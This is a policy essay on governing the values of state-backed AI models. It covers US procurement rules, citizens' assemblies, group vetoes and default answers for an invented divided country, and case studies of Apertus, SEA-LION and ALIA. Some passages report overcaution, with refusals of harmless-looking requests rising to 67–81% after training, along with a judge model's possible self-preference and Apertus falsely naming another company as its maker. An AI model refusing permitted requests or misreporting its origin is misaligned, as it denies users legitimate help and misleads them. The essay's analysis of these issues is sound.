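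The only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The White House budget office (OMB) left that example out when it restated the principle in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This guidance requires agencies to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They had until March 2026 to update their procurement rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) and other agencies have since issued their own instructions for contracts.

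Later rules differ in how much of the original language they keep. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, issued a contract clause that took effect in October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most of the language about unbiased AI and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. But it also gives officials more discretion. They may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and may suspend a model at any time, whereas an earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. The Pentagon has kept the original language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October makes compliance with the two principles mandatory and supplies adaptable contract templates.

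The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), separates the question of whether Trump's executive order is constitutional from whether its principles are sound. Critics disagree about its constitutionality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* raises serious First Amendment concerns about free speech. R Street's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* considers a conflict unlikely because the order doesn't directly regulate how companies make or use models. Both object that the order doesn't define its key terms, which R Street argues would let this and later administrations interpret them as they like.

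The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggests that if a chatbot's answer offends the administration and spreads online, officials might threaten to withhold contracts until the company changes the model. Hickok (2026) has nearly the opposite complaint, that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Both could be right, since a rule that companies can easily satisfy on paper may still give officials a pretext for punishing one of them.

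The American rules are also a poor defence against incumbent capture. The GSA clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias. If the invented country copied the clause, the ministry would learn of every such change, but the opposition might not be told. The neutrality principle requires the model to be neutral, but its specific ban on developers covers only judgments they build in intentionally. A developer whose model picked up a preference for X from state broadcasts would not have broken that ban, and a ministry that liked X would have little reason to enforce the broader requirement.

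### Buying a model or building one

A state that builds its own model can use all ten powers, while one that rents a model leaves several of them to the supplier. Lu and colleagues describe arrangements in between. A government can pay for a dedicated copy of a model without unexpected version changes, or license a company's base model and do the post-training itself. France and Germany have announced a partnership with Mistral AI and the software company SAP in which a board of European nationals would oversee the system.

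A supplier can refuse a government's terms, and the government can then stop doing business with it. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, from March 2026, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which had reportedly insisted on being free to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". After the dispute, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology.

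Suppliers can also bargain over the rules. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to a draft of the GSA's AI clause, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version dropped most of that wording. It also said that a supplier terminated for cause must pay no more than 25% of the affected order's value towards removing its model.

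The government also got its clause to override any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A large foreign company might refuse to sell to a small country that demanded the same.

Buyers often know less about the model than the seller does. OMB warns agencies that when they buy through a reseller, the information they get depends on the original developer's cooperation. The public may know even less, because governments often keep the details of these contracts confidential, as Lu and colleagues note.

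A foreign supplier's refusal could protect B and C. If the company's rules forbid political propaganda, it might reject a system prompt that prescribes X. But it might equally reject Y as too controversial, or accept X to keep the contract. The invented country's citizens did not elect the company, and its next update could undo the assembly's decision even if no one in the ministry asked for the change.

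## Binding the state to the result

The ministry could write the assembly's decision into its contract with the supplier, so that no update may replace Y. But the ministry and the supplier can amend that contract whenever they agree. B and C speakers need someone outside the ministry with the power to enforce the decision.

### How much of the decision to give away

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process. For the official summary of the conflict, the levels would look like this:

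| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry alone |
| 1 | The ministry, after hearing an assembly it chose to call on a question it chose to ask |
| 2 | The assembly, unless the ministry amends or vetoes the result under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The assembly, with no veto |
| 4 | The assembly, which must also meet whenever a set condition arises, such as a new version of the model |
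| 5 | Public bodies that check one another and also decide when and how assemblies meet |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution at level 1, because the company could decide how much of it to use. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on the company's social networks, has level 4 power over individual posts, but it can only advise on general policy, which is level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

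A state can put different subjects at different levels. It might leave the model's tone at level 1 and put the conflict and the government's own record at level 4. It can also make a result binding for a limited time, such as two years. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels too fast, since a binding vote by a badly informed or unrepresentative assembly locks in a poor decision.

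Another question is whether the authority can bind itself legally and technically. The invented country would need a statute that a court can enforce. It could also require two digital keys to change the system prompt or the model, with the ministry holding one and somebody else holding the other. A ministry that holds both keys is still at level 1 in practice, regardless of the statute.

### Safeguards and what they cost

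An independent commission is the obvious holder of the second key. It would also draw the sample, fill the candidate pool and choose the experts, so the ministry would lose most of its ten powers. The commission would cost money and slow down urgent corrections, and a government that appoints all its members would still control it. Many countries run elections through such a body. Belgium's German-speaking community has gone further since 2019 by having a permanent council of citizens, drawn by lot, choose the subjects for citizens' assemblies.

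The parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. A duty to publish reasons makes it harder for a government to drop a few awkward recommendations and advertise the rest. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes a plain-language rulebook, a log of every change, advance notice of important changes, and a right to petition for amendments, with a duty to respond to each petition.

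Publication takes little effort, but it can make a bad process look good. Abiri cites a survey in China which found that the outward forms of law made people see even online censorship as more legitimate, without guaranteed rights or independent courts. A ministry could therefore gain support by publishing clear rules that it doesn't follow.

For that reason Abiri also wants a credible way to appeal. Anyone affected could challenge the model's conduct, an impartial body would reconsider it by a published deadline, and the remedy could correct the rule as well as the single answer. If the assembly chose Y and a B speaker's child received X, a tribunal could order the ministry to restore the approved version. One drawback is that judges may end up ruling on history. Another is that a government that controls the judges can allow appeals without risk to itself.

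Abiri advises making the rules in places that people already regard as authoritative, which is harder in a divided country. Speakers of language A may feel that parliament represents them, while speakers of language B see it as the body that sent the army. An assembly with equal seats for each group might have the opposite problem, with B speakers accepting its authority and A speakers doubting it.

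Publishing the model's weights and system prompt would give a tribunal some of the evidence it needs. An opposition party could run its own copy and compare its answers with those of the official service. A lasting difference would suggest that the service was running something other than what the state had published. Training records would show whether engineers had used the assembly's comparisons. Switzerland has released Apertus with open weights and documented training data. However, anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, some training records contain private information, and a foreign supplier may refuse to allow publication.

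An outside auditor can inspect records that the state can't publish. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest what to measure. They treat the finished system as a voting rule that turns people's stated preferences into an answer, and convert the properties that theorists demand of voting rules into tests. One property, participation, requires that nobody get a worse result by taking part. An auditor could train one copy of the model with C's comparisons and one without, then calculate

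participation score = tests in which C speakers like the first copy's answer at least as well ÷ all tests.

If they preferred the copy trained without their input on 30 of 100 questions, the score would be 0.70. Equal treatment alone proves little, because a model that uses nobody's input also treats everyone equally. Another test therefore compares the model with a version trained on no public input. If everyone, or a clear majority, prefers that version's answers, the consultation has done harm.

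Bachmann and colleagues would require much more of a state than an audit. They want public input at every stage, from whether to build the model at all to which documents it searches when answering, and they want each group's weight decided democratically. The public would set the conditions for launch before training began. If one condition were 50% approval in every language group, a model that C speakers approved of only 40% of the time could not launch. But the researchers don't propose institutions to enforce any of this, and they don't cover monitoring after launch. Someone other than the ministry must also pay the auditor. National audit offices, which usually report to parliament, are a reasonable precedent.

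Finally, the state can leave people free to use other models, in line with the safeguards against AI monopolies that Steingrüber and Baum recommend. Schools would have to accept work prepared with any tool, and offices would have to accept claims written without the state's model. This freedom weakens the ministry's power to coerce, though it doesn't change what the state says in its own name. It helps C speakers least, since they have the fewest alternatives, and A and B speakers may end up using separate models that give different accounts of the war. Most democracies accept a similar risk in broadcasting, where public channels compete with private ones.

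### What happened to public broadcasters

Broadcasting is also where states have the most experience funding a public voice in several languages. Switzerland's national broadcaster makes programmes in four languages. German-speaking Switzerland supplies roughly 70% of the licence fee revenue and receives less than half of it, while Italian speakers supply about 4% and receive more than a fifth. A model that worked well in C's language would need a similar subsidy.

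Belgium has separate broadcasters for its Dutch, French and German speakers, each answerable to its own community. No community can control another's news, but the communities have little news in common. This lack of common ground is also the main objection to steering a model by language. Bosnia tried to combine separate and shared broadcasting. Its laws require a national broadcaster and two regional ones to share fee income and form a joint corporation. The broadcasters never formed the corporation, and the national one has repeatedly come close to shutting down, largely because the broadcaster in the Serb-run region kept money it owed.

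Governments have taken over broadcasters both by force and by statute. In July 1990, Serbian police occupied the television station in Pristina, Kosovo, and the authorities ended its Albanian-language programmes and dismissed more than a thousand Albanian employees. In Poland, which is largely monolingual, a law passed at the end of 2015 let a minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. A year later the constitutional court found that the law had wrongly sidelined the broadcasting council, but the governing party kept control of the broadcasters. The next government removed the managers in December 2023, using a method whose legality many lawyers doubted.

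South Africa's broadcaster, which serves all the country's official spoken languages, came through a smaller crisis better than Poland's. In 2016 its executives banned footage of violent protests and dismissed journalists who objected. The regulator ordered an end to the ban within weeks, and a court reinstated several of the journalists. The difference seems to be that outside bodies could give orders and management obeyed them. A ministry can change a system prompt much faster than it can replace a newsroom, so a rule that prevents the change, such as the second key, is probably more useful than an order to reverse it.

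### Power-sharing or incentives for moderation

All these safeguards restrain the ministry, but they don't stop A from outvoting B and C. Political scientists disagree about how a constitution should prevent this.

*Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (Lijphart, 1998) describes power-sharing as a system that combines a government including every important group, maximum autonomy for each group, proportional representation, and a minority veto on the most vital matters. Leaders in the Netherlands, Lebanon, Colombia and elsewhere arrived at this system independently, mostly under the threat of violence, and Lijphart takes this as a sign that it is the rational choice. In comparisons of stable democracies, those with the related "consensus" institutions managed the economy and public order about as well as majoritarian ones, and had higher turnout and better representation of minorities. Lijphart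 allows that a cooperative culture may explain both the institutions and the results. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (Lijphart, 2004) recommends little or no use of referendums, so Lijphart would be unlikely to settle X, Y and Z by a national vote.

For a model, power-sharing might mean giving each group proportional seats on the commission, control over folk songs and forms of address in its own language, and a veto over the summary of the conflict. However, Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, names the absence of a majority group and rough economic equality as the two most important conditions for success, and the invented country has a majority group.

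Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, argues that majorities want majority rule, so they accept guarantees for minorities only while they themselves are weak, and try to escape them afterwards. Greek Cypriots abandoned Cyprus's power-sharing constitution within three years. Of 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, Horowitz counts about 20 that adopted any form of power-sharing in central government and nine where it lasted more than five years. Where it lasts, each group can block the others. In 2014 Horowitz judged the resulting stalemate very severe in Belgium and Bosnia and milder in Northern Ireland.

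Horowitz prefers rules that make politicians need votes from outside their own group. To win Nigeria's presidency, a candidate must get at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states. In Malaysia, the leading Malay party formed an alliance with representatives of Chinese voters before independence because a rival threatened to split the Malay vote. Horowitz concedes that such arrangements can decay. Malaysia's dominant party redrew constituencies in favour of Malay voters, and the Chinese and Indian parties in its coalition fell from 40 seats in 2004 to 11 in 2013.

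Another of these rules is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates and the weakest drop out until someone has a majority. This gives candidates a reason to seek second-choice votes from other groups. Reilly (1997), in *The alternative vote and ethnic accommodation*, found support for the theory in three elections in Papua New Guinea. Fraenkel and Grofman (2007), in *The Merits of Neo-Downsian Modeling of the Alternative Vote*, argue that Horowitz greatly exaggerates the worldwide evidence.

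The alternative vote would not help B and C on the conflict, because X has 60% of first choices and would win on the first count. Horowitz's incentives depend on a divided majority, and A is divided on the government's record. The governing party's supporters in A are 45% of the country and A's opposition voters are 15%, so neither group can win alone, and each has a reason to offer B or C something in return for support.

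The broadest evidence, however, comes from *Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017), which covers the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down. Group guarantees, such as reserved offices and vetoes, helped democracy survive only after recent civil conflict. After such conflict, federalism and other territorial divisions of power tended to destabilise democracies. Independent courts, neutral commissions and protected rights helped whether or not there had been a recent war. The invented country's war ended two generations ago, so on this evidence it should put the commission and the courts before group vetoes.

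Formal rules may also matter less than who holds power. The American Prospect (2012) reports that since 1945, 90 armed ethnic conflicts began as rebellions by groups excluded from power, while 20 were between groups that shared it. But it finds that political institutions don't reliably determine which groups are included.

### When every group has a veto

Suppose the invented country adopts group vetoes anyway. A proposal to change the model's answer on a contested question then needs a majority of the whole country and a majority in every language group. Belgium uses a stricter version for some laws, which need two thirds of all votes in parliament and a majority in each of its two main language groups. In the table, everyone votes according to their ranking.

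| Current answer | Proposed answer | Overall support | Groups in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 40% | B, C | X stays |
| X | Z | 40% | B, C | X stays |
| Y | X | 60% | A | Y stays |
| Y | Z | 25% | B | Y stays |
| Z | X | 60% | A | Z stays |
| Z | Y | 75% | A, C | Z stays |

Under the veto, whichever option is in place first can never be replaced, even if it is Z, which 60% of the country ranks last. The veto protects B and C from X only if X is not already in place, so a ministry could make X permanent by launching the model with it a week before the rule took effect. The ministry would not even have to choose X openly if the training text already favoured X.

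The same problem arises with coverage of the government's record. Suppose the governing party's supporters want the model to leave out court rulings against ministers, and everyone else wants them mentioned. If the model already mentions them, a proposal to stop has the support of 55.5% of the country but fails in B and C. If the model leaves them out, a proposal to mention them gets 44.5% overall and only 25% in A. Neither proposal passes, so the model keeps whichever practice the ministry starts with. A's opposition voters have no veto because they are not a language group. Juon (2020) uses the term "corporate power-sharing" for this type of arrangement, which gives quotas and vetoes to specific ethnic groups.

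Requiring a national majority and the support of any two of the three groups would loosen the rule a little. Y could then replace Z, but nothing could replace X. If the state dropped the national majority and required only the support of two groups, Y could replace X and nothing could replace Y. But B and C, with 40% of the people, would then overrule the other 60%.

### Defaults that expire

A fixed date for revision seems the natural remedy, so that the official answer would lapse after, say, three years unless the public renewed it. In Canada, for example, legislatures may override certain constitutional rights, but each override lapses after five years unless they pass it again.

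The state must be careful about whether it lets the vetoes or the answer expire. South Africa's 1994 interim constitution gave minorities some guarantees that, according to Horowitz, effectively had a sunset clause. If B's and C's vetoes lapsed in that way, A could wait and then install X by an ordinary majority. If the answer lapses and the vetoes remain, the effect depends on how the model behaves when the groups can't agree on a replacement.

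A group will block Y if it prefers the fallback. On the earlier satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, Y scores 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The next table compares these scores with those of four possible fallbacks.

| If nobody agrees, the model | A | B | C | Who blocks Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes back to X | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| goes back to Z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| gives one answer for the whole term, drawn by lot with odds of 60% X, 15% Y, 25% Z | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.275 | A |
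| gives one answer for the whole term, drawn by lot with equal odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nobody, if A and B dislike gambling |

Expiry therefore achieves nothing if the old answer returns by default. A lottery weighted by population also fails, because A does better by gambling than by compromising. Equal odds narrowly remove that advantage, but the country would have to accept a real chance of getting X or Z for three years.

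A neutral starting rule avoids the lottery. Until the groups agreed on a summary, the model would give only the dates and the death toll. If every group rated this at 0.3, they would all prefer Y, which would pass with a majority in each, while X would fail in B and C and Z would fail in A. But A's schools and broadcasters already teach X, so A speakers may be content with a model that gives no summary. If they rated that at 0.6, A would block Y and the model would continue to give no summary. The starting rule is neutral only if the groups hear roughly equal amounts about the war from other sources.

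The third remedy is a rule that always selects an answer. At each revision, the existing answer competes with the other candidates on equal terms. Maximin training and the proportional veto then both choose Y from X, Y and Z, whichever answer the model gave before. No group can win by refusing to agree, so this seems the best of the three remedies. However, the result depends more on which candidates are in the pool, which the independent commission would have to control. Answers might also change too often if opinion were finely balanced, but a minimum term of a few years would limit that.

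A still has to accept the rule. Horowitz finds that majorities agree to share power when they are divided and one side needs minority votes, or when no group knows who will suffer next, as in Nigeria after its civil war and years of military rule. In the invented country, B, C and A's opposition voters make up 55% of the population. They could pass the rule if A's opposition needed allies to win office and the governing party's supporters in B and C voted with their language groups on this question.

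A later majority could repeal the rule just as easily. The double majority is useful here because it tends to preserve whatever exists, which does less harm to a procedure than to an answer. If every language group had to consent before parliament changed the commission, the revision dates or the selection rule, those would survive a change of government, while the answers could still change at each revision. The commission's budget and appointments would need the same protection, since Malaysia's bargain weakened through the drawing of constituencies even though its founding parties stayed in the coalition. Mistakes in the procedure would also be hard to correct, so the country should try it for one term before entrenching it.

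## How national models have been given their values so far

Switzerland probably has the fullest public record of how a state-funded model got its values. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built its model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Swiss Confederation funded and supported the model, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025), but researchers decided how it should behave.

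Switzerland has a language majority about as large as the invented country's. By official figures, roughly 62% of residents have German as a main language, 23% French, 8% Italian and 0.5% Romansh. But Switzerland has had no civil war within living memory, so a method that works there might fail on X, Y and Z.

### A charter written by the project

The project's values are set out in the Swiss AI Charter, whose first version dates from August 2025. The charter has 11 articles, divided into 68 numbered clauses, and is a little over two pages long. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that the team based it on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. They describe no public input into the draft, whereas participants in the American experiment with a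 collective constitution proposed principles themselves.

Several articles, such as those on accuracy, preventing harm and admitting to being an AI, could apply to any chatbot. Article 7, on collective decisions, is more distinctively Swiss. Under it, the model should build consensus instead of promoting winner-take-all outcomes, prefer local solutions, and encourage steady steps over abrupt change. The preference for steady steps is not neutral, because a B speaker who wants the official account of the war corrected at once could fairly object that it favours the existing account.

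The charter seems to lean towards Y on the conflict, because under it the model should acknowledge several viewpoints and avoid taking sides too soon. But it also puts factual correctness above style, and many A speakers regard X as a fact. Another clause distinguishes defending fundamental rights from taking partisan positions, and a B speaker might see Z as a defence of rights. All three groups could approve the charter and still disagree about which sentence it requires.

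### What 163 residents approved

The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each person read all 11 articles in random order, presented as hypothetical principles for chatbots such as ChatGPT, and said how far chatbots should follow them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that agreement averaged 97.3% among answers that took a side. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on staying within professional limits in fields such as medicine and law. Only 0.3% of all answers were "always/definitely not".

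The survey is decent evidence that few people like its participants object to the articles. If half the participants had found the article on consensus offensive, the team would have noticed. The team's conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values is a much stronger claim, and the survey doesn't support it.

The numbers are slightly unclear. About 88% of participants passed an attention check, which leaves roughly 143 people. One person in 143 is 0.7%, but many entries in the published table are 0.5%, which would fit about 185 answers per article. The 11 agreement rates in the table also average 96.4%, not 97.3%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result, but an outsider would need the individual answers to resolve them.

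Who took part matters more. The participants had signed up for online studies or for experiments at a university in German-speaking Switzerland, so they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 163 people would include no Romansh speakers 44% of the time, if they make up 0.5% of the population (0.995¹⁶³ = 0.44). A random sample of 143 would include none 49% of the time, and it would include about 11 Italian speakers, too few to estimate their opinion to within 30 percentage points if they were evenly split.

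The published results are not broken down by language region. If every Italian and Romansh speaker had rejected an article and everyone else had approved it, agreement in a proportional sample would still have been about 91.5%, only a point below the lowest figure in the real survey. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers could not have detected it from the national figure alone.

People also judged each article as a whole. Article 3 has nine clauses, covering courtesy, accessibility, neutrality and compromise, so someone who disliked one clause couldn't reject it alone. Participants couldn't add a principle or compare the charter with a rival, and they saw no answers from a model trained on it. Bell and colleagues found that people's approval of single principles was a poor predictor of which constitution they preferred overall. It must be an even worse predictor of how they would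 judge a model's answers.

In a second task, participants ranked the articles by importance. Knowledge and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. The articles on collective decisions, long-term thinking and conflicts between values ranked relatively low. A divided country would depend most on some of these low-ranked articles, but residents who approve of them may not want them to take priority over accuracy.

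### A separate path for controversial questions

The team divided its training prompts in two, because few people would want a charter on consensus to influence the answer to an arithmetic question. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rated how much the answer to each prompt would depend on the respondent's ideology, from 0 for a technical question to 3 for one where ideology would decide the answer. After the team added prompts from other collections, including PRISM, the controversial path had 72,698 prompts and the ordinary path had 380,537.

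The chosen sorting method matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, who agreed unanimously on only 52% of items. Sorting mistakes matter because the two paths use different judges. On the ordinary path, a ready-made reward model scored answers for general quality, without consulting the charter. "When did the army put down the rebellion?" looks like a request for a date, so it could easily take the ordinary path, where nothing would check its use of the word "rebellion" against the charter.

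On the controversial path, models from Meta and Alibaba wrote candidate answers while playing invented personas or a persona based on the charter. Apertus contributed ten answers of its own to each prompt. Qwen3-32B then received the full charter, the question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without giving reasons. The team used the model's probabilities for all nine numbers:

score = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + … + 9 × *p*(9).

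If the judge gave a 50% chance to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the score would be 7.1. The judge also compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

Training rewarded an answer for its rank against ten of Apertus's own answers, rather than for its score. An answer that scored at least as high as eight of the ten received a reward of 0.8, whether it was ahead by a tenth of a point or by five points. A slight but consistent preference in the judge, Qwen3-32B, therefore has the same effect as a strong one. If the judge scored every version of Y at 7.2 and every version of X at 7.1, training would favour Y as firmly as if the scores had been 9 and 1.

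To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, adding wrong facts, bad logic or typing errors, and then tested whether the judge's scores fell at each step. This shows that the judge can detect a spoiled answer, but not that it applies "avoid taking sides too soon" as Swiss residents would, which is the harder part of judging answers to controversial questions.

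### A judge from Alibaba

Qwen3-32B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a foreign model interpreted a charter of Swiss constitutional values. The project has continued to rely on Alibaba's models.

The Qwen models are a practical choice because they are strong and anyone can download them and repeat the scoring, which isn't possible with a closed model that its owner may withdraw. They also do well on questions about Switzerland. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 67.9% on SwitzerlandQA, the project's own test of Swiss geography, history and civic life, while the Apertus model of similar size scored 64.6%.

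The worry is more about the judge model's biases than its knowledge. Chinese rules restrict political content, and two Qwen models in the earlier name-swapping test often rejected a premise for one country and accepted it for another. A judge with those biases might mark down a fair answer about Taiwan or Tibet but handle a dispute between Zurich and Geneva well. An American judge would have different biases. The published tests of Apertus do not show this kind of damage. The team manually tested the 2026 models with questions about disputed territories and found minimal partiality.

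Other evidence suggests that traits can pass between models unnoticed. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company created it, especially in lower-resource languages, although the 2025 version did not. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data and found nothing that taught the model this claim. They suspect the claim came from model-written text, either on the web or in the worked reasoning they used for training. If a model can pick up a false identity this way, it could presumably pick up a political attitude too, which would be much harder to spot.

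### What changed in 2026

The project released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Public AI, which runs the model's international service, notes in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the Swiss AI Charter is now called the Apertus Charter. The new name is more accurate, since the project wrote the document and no Swiss public body adopted it.

In 2025, the team planned to open the charter to revision by institutions, communities and other interested parties, but no such revision appears to have taken place by October 2026. The charter in the new training instructions still has 11 articles, and Xu and colleagues cite the 2025 report as its source. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the model before the release, but they were checking whether it was ready to deploy. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a presentation by Schlag, one of the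 project's leaders, describes the charter as the team's current view of how models should behave. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than "shared Swiss values".

Schlag also explains that the project trains Apertus's behaviour without direct human feedback, and that diverse openly available models judge its answers. Xu and colleagues' account of version 1.5, however, describes two judges, both from the Qwen family. A large Qwen model scored answers for the first round of preference training, which only the larger Apertus model received. A smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, judged the next round for both Apertus models and was the only judge to apply the charter. The project also used two judges in 2025, but the one for ordinary prompts was a reward model built on Meta's Llama.

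In that first round, 12 of the 24 models that supplied candidate answers were also Qwen models, and together they wrote about 76% of the preferred answers. The judge, itself a Qwen model, wrote 21.6%, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-preference. Some of Qwen's share is to be expected, since the pool included several of the strongest Qwen models and many weak competitors.

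The charter now has its own short stage of training:

1. Apertus answers a prompt.
2. Qwen3.6-27B reads the prompt, the answer and the charter, and writes one or two sentences of advice.
3. A fixed copy of Apertus receives the prompt with the advice added, and calculates how likely each fragment of the original answer would now be.
4. Training moves Apertus towards those probabilities, although it sees only the original prompt.

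The judge now outputs written reasons, which is an improvement on a bare number. But this stage uses only 8,354 prompts, all from an English-language collection about safety. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. This version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but its mathematics scores fell by about 3%. The team therefore kept the Qwen judge, though a state that prioritised its charter over mathematics might have chosen differently.

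The team measures how closely each version follows the charter, in one language only. The scores rose as follows:

| After | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| Preference training | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Charter training | 66.7 | not used |

Preference training raised both scores by more than 20 points, although its judges never saw the charter and rated only general qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The charter's first two articles concern much the same qualities, so the score probably rewards good answers in general. A model could score well without handling a political dispute in the way Article 7 sets out.

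The larger model was released without charter training, because the training had made it worse at mathematics in early trials. Xu and colleagues later traced the problem to an inconsistent technical setting, and a corrected run raised the charter score by only 2.4%. Public AI's main chat service uses this model.

Both models also became far more cautious. On a set of harmless-looking requests that resemble dangerous ones, refusals rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final rate. In the invented country, a pupil who asked how the army had cleared B's villages might also be refused, and would be left with the account taught at school.

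### Apertus and the three tests

There was no vote on the charter, so German speakers could not outvote anyone, but no rule protected smaller groups either. Although Article 7 may lead the model to describe several viewpoints, it gave Romansh speakers no say in the charter's contents.

Work on Romansh has focused much more on the language than on its speakers as a public. The 2025 training data included nearly 47,000 examples for its written varieties, and SwitzerlandQA has a Romansh version. However, the hand tests before the 2026 release covered only English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Serbian was included as a lower-resource language, and its results show why Romansh should have been tested too. The models consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages, but not in Serbian.

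On the second test, the project can change almost everything without anyone's consent. Between the two versions it renamed the charter, replaced the judge, changed the prompts and left the charter stage out of the larger model. Most of this was ordinary engineering, and none of it looks like manipulation. A government that wanted a different charter would have to pressure two universities, which is harder than instructing a ministry, but the survey wouldn't stop it. The survey is at level 1 at most on the scale by Ovadya and colleagues.

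Whoever runs a copy of the model can also change its behaviour. The standard system prompt for version 1.5 is two sentences about the model's identity and abilities. The prompt on *apertus v1.5*, the model's page on LM Studio, a service for running models on one's own computer, is much longer. It summarises the charter and includes instructions to emphasise consensus and federalism and to use Swiss styles of German, French and Italian, but none for writing Romansh. People using the same weights may therefore get different answers, depending on who set up the service.

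Apertus does best on the third test. The project publishes the weights, training data, code, charter and judge's instructions, along with copies of the model from each stage of post-training. An opposition party could put the same question to the smaller model before and after charter training and see what changed. It could also replace Qwen with another judge and count how many rankings were reversed. Nobody could run either check on a closed commercial model. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation by AIAL, already assesses the published summary of the training data section by section. But however much code the project publishes, outsiders cannot tell what Italian speakers think of Article 7 unless someone reports their answers separately.

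### Singapore and Spain

Developers of other publicly backed models have put more work into languages than into asking people about values. Two examples are Singapore, which has adapted foreign models, and Spain, which has trained its own.

SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, and serves a region with many states and languages, including Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Recent versions start from models by Google or Alibaba, which AI Singapore trains further on text from Southeast Asia. One version is built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Apertus's Swiss developers used the same model in 2025 to sort prompts, write some of the candidate answers and score them. Alibaba's choices can influence the answers more directly in SEA-LION's case, because Qwen3-32B is the base of the model itself.

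SEA-LION's developers state in the model cards, the descriptions published with the models, that they have not aligned several releases for safety, and they leave that work to whoever deploys them. This may be sensible for a model used in countries with very different laws, but a ministry adopting SEA-LION would have to settle the contested questions itself or accept whatever the base model does.

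The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built Spain's ALIA family of models and trained the largest, which has 40 billion parameters, from scratch. It doubled the weight of Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician text in the training data and halved that of English. This resembles oversampling a small group in a survey, except that the units are documents instead of people. The reweighting should help the model write better Basque, but whether the model reflects what Basque speakers think depends on who wrote the Basque documents.

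Neither project appears to have published a charter of values or asked the public to approve one.

| | Apertus | SEA-LION | ALIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the values | The project team, with Qwen models as judges | The base model's maker, AI Singapore and each deployer | No named author of a set of values |
| Whom they consulted about values | 163 residents, after drafting | No known public consultation | No known public consultation |
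| Main language effort | More than 1,000 languages, with special data for Romansh | Languages of Southeast Asia | Spain's four main languages, among 35 European ones |
| What outsiders can inspect | Weights, data, code, charter and judge's instructions | Weights and model cards | Weights and a description of the data |

Neither SEA-LION nor ALIA has a vote that a majority could win or a rule that would protect a minority. Larger groups can still gain an advantage because they usually write more of the training text. Spain's weighting of that text reduces their advantage over speakers of three smaller languages.

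AI Singapore can replace the base model, and with it many of the model's behaviours, without asking anyone. It has already switched between Google's and Alibaba's models. The Barcelona centre controls its own training from the start, so it depends less on a foreign supplier, but no public decision about values limits what it or the Spanish government may change.

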